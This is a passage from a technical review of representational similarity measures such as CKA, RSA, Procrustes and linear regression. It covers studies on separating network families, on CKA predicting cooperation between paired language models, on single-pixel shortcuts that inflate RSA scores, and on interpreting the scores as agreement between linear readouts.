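Neuroscientists often use linear regression, under the name *linear predictivity*, to compare models with brains. It did badly in these tests because it is too flexible. Bo and colleagues found that linear regression could predict untrained networks' activations well from those of trained networks, so it gave high scores to pairs that behave very differently.

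The statistic *d′* measures how well each score separated groups. It is the average score within groups minus the average score between groups, divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.5 and the spread is 0.1, *d′* is 3. For separating trained from untrained networks, *d′* was 3.73 with Procrustes but only 0.55 with regression.

The untrained networks may also have raised the correlations in the table. They behave so differently from trained ones that any score that separates the two will correlate with behaviour. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested coarse distinctions like this one, which may be why CKA did so well in their study but ranked only eighth for images in *ReSi*.

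Architecture had little effect on behaviour. The behavioural measure that best separated convolutional networks from transformers had a *d′* of only 0.61. Some similarity scores separated them more clearly, especially *soft matching* (1.61), which compares individual units but lets a unit in one network partly match several units in the other. A similarity score can therefore detect real differences between networks even when those differences have little effect on behaviour.

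*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* instead tests whether similarity scores can separate families of networks. It compares 35 image models trained on the same images, grouped by architecture and training method. RSA separated the families best, with a *d′* of 3.95, followed by CKA (3.91), soft matching (3.59), Procrustes (2.96), regression (2.09) and SVCCA (1.02). Scores that preserve distances between inputs or the responses of individual units did better than those that allow flexible mappings.

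The study found a similar pattern in fMRI recordings of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. Here, a good score should rate a visual region in one person as more similar to the same region in another person than to a different region. The study left out CCA for the brain data because CCA scores were too high with so many voxels relative to the number of photographs.

Combining all the scores raised *d′* for the model families to 12.42, while averaging them did not produce a comparable gain. However, the method of combining them also strengthens links between close neighbours and weakens others. The study did not apply this sharpening to the individual scores, so some of the improvement may come from it.

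### Similarity between language models that interact

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, tested whether CKA predicts how well two language models work together. They paired 23 open models with each other and with themselves, giving 276 pairs. For each pair, they ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through both models and averaged the CKA scores over every combination of layers.

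The pairs then played four games that reward cooperation or anticipating the other player. In one, a model chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and its partner had to guess it. The most similar pairs guessed about 66 percent more words than the least similar, according to a regression that allowed for differences between individual models. Similar pairs also earned more in the games where they could contribute to a shared pot or had to divide a dollar.

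In four creative tasks, pairs of models brainstormed together and then wrote separately. Pairs with higher CKA similarity produced less varied work, especially when writing haiku. As CKA rose from 0 to 1, the expected number of distinct haiku out of ten fell by about 3.4. Writing quality showed no consistent trend with CKA.

Similar models may do better in some of the games simply because they make similar choices. Potter and colleagues found that this explained the results of a number-guessing game, but not those of the shared pot or the divided dollar. CKA also remained the strongest predictor of cooperation after they controlled for model family, tokenizer, difference in size, and whether a model was playing with itself. But with these controls, going from the least to the most similar pair raised cooperation by only 0.06 standard deviations, if the outcomes were scaled as the text describes.

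These results don't show that similar representations cause cooperation, because training on much of the same text could produce both. Potter and colleagues suggest that CKA may be a useful indicator of such hidden factors. The lowest score, 0.106, is strange for such an indicator because it was between two sizes of Gemma 3, which come from the same family.

### A high score from a single pixel

The strongest evidence against inferring similar processing from similar geometry comes from Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They built pairs of networks that used different features of an image but still had high RSA scores. The construction had four steps:

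1. They trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how dissimilar its activations were for each pair of the ten categories.
2. They looked for ten pixel positions, one per category, such that the distances between positions followed the same order as those dissimilarities. They kept random layouts with a rank correlation above 0.70, then adjusted them until it exceeded 0.90.
3. They added the matching pixel to every photograph and trained another network on the altered photographs.
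4. They compared the two networks using RSA.

The network trained with the pixels relied on them, classifying the altered photographs perfectly but doing little better than guessing when the pixels were missing. The ordinary network ignored the pixels and was equally accurate either way. Yet on the altered photographs, the RSA score between these two networks was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks.

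The toy example shows why this can happen. Suppose a network ignores the animal or vehicle in a picture and outputs only the position of a coloured dot. If the dot is at (0, 0) for the cat, (3, 0) for the dog, (0, 4) for the truck and (3, 4) for the bus, the network's activation vectors are the same as those of layer A. Comparing the network with layer A would then give a perfect result on every score described earlier, including CKA and Procrustes. Adding another similarity score on the same pictures would not help here, although Dujmović and colleagues recommend combining RSA with other methods.

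Testing with different pictures would help distinguish the two networks. Without the added pixels, this network would give all four inputs the same vector, while a network that recognises the objects would still give them different vectors. In the real experiment, the RSA score was low when the test photographs had no added pixels. Another good test would be to put the ship's pixel on a photograph of a dog, because the two networks would then assign different categories.

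The choice of inputs can change the similarity score even without an added clue. In a simpler simulation, Dujmović and colleagues compared a system based on the straight-line distance between inputs with one based on the angle between them. When the inputs formed clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are far apart by both measures, the two systems had similar geometry. When the clusters were centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are far apart in distance but lie in the same direction from the origin, the similarity was low.

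Dujmović and colleagues partly answered the obvious objection that the pixel layouts were contrived to match the target network. They used the 92 images that Kriegeskorte and colleagues had used to compare humans and monkeys, but this time they placed the pixels by hand, without using the brain data. They put the pixels for animate categories close together and away from those for inanimate ones, with faces and bodies forming smaller groups. According to RSA, a network that relied on these pixels matched human visual cortex as well as an ordinary network did. The score was significantly lower when the pixel positions were random.

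Colour, texture and shape could follow the same hierarchy in natural photographs, since animals that are alike in one way tend to be alike in others. Dujmović and colleagues therefore say that mistaken inferences from RSA are probable, not just possible. But they acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether such a feature explains any published result. Finding out would require images in which the suspected features vary independently, and researchers may not know which features to suspect. They could instead choose images about which the models being compared make different predictions.

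### Similarity as agreement between readouts

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some connection between geometry and function. A unit in the next layer usually starts by taking a weighted sum of the current layer's activations, called a *linear readout*. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show that several similarity scores measure how well the best linear readouts from two layers agree, averaged over many possible tasks.

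Let *z* be a target with one number for each of *m* inputs. For a centred activation matrix *X*, we choose the weights *w* that make the readout *Xw* follow the target, with a penalty *b* on large weights:

$$\max_w\; \frac{1}{m}z^\top Xw - \frac{b}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Xw = \frac{1}{bm}XX^\top z = \frac{1}{bm}Kz$$

The best readout is therefore the Gram matrix *K* times the target, apart from a constant. A second layer with Gram matrix *L* gives *Lz* in the same way, and the dot product of the two readouts measures their agreement. If the target values are random, with variance 1 and no correlation between inputs, the average agreement is

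$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Kz)\cdot(Lz)\right] = \sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}$$

This is the numerator of linear CKA. Dividing it by the square root of the product of each layer's average agreement with itself gives CKA. If the penalty applies to the size of the readout's output instead of the weights, the result is the mean squared CCA score.

For example, suppose the target is −1 for the cat, 1 for the bus and 0 for the other two inputs. When the readouts are scaled to put the cat at −1 and the bus at 1, the readout from layer A puts the dog at −0.28, on the cat's side, while the readout from layer C puts it at 0.67, on the bus's side. Without a penalty on large weights, both layers can reproduce the target exactly, which is why CCA gives them a perfect score.

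Schütt (2024) takes a related approach in *Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations*, drawing the readout weights at random and asking how easily someone could tell from the resulting outputs which of two representations produced them. For a fixed amount of noise, the answer also depends only on the Gram matrices.

### What agreement between readouts guarantees

If CKA is 1, the two Gram matrices are proportional, so the best readouts agree for every target, apart from their scale. This result holds only for the inputs tested and for readouts with this penalty on the weights. It is compatible with the single-pixel experiment because two layers can support the same readouts on photographs with the pixels but different ones on photographs without them.

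A score just below 1 guarantees much less about any particular task. Suppose two layers share one strong pattern of variation across the inputs, and each also has a weak pattern, with a hundredth of the variance, that is unrelated to the other layer's weak pattern. Linear CKA between the layers is 0.9999, but if the task depends on the first layer's weak pattern, a readout from the second layer can't recover any of it. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the targets on which two layers' readouts agree most and least, which would reveal a problem like this.

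They show that the Procrustes distance is stricter, because a small distance guarantees a small average difference between the readouts, but the reverse need not hold. In the example above, the Procrustes angle is about 8 degrees, which would still look like a close match in most studies, while angular CKA is less than 1 degree.

The random targets are also unlike real tasks. Two nearly identical photographs of a dog would get unrelated target values, but a real task would usually require the same answer for both. Researchers interested in one task can use that task's target instead, as Harvey and colleagues suggest for testing specific hypotheses. The calculation would still find the best readout for that target under the chosen penalty, but the network's later layers may have learned a different readout or may not use that information at all.
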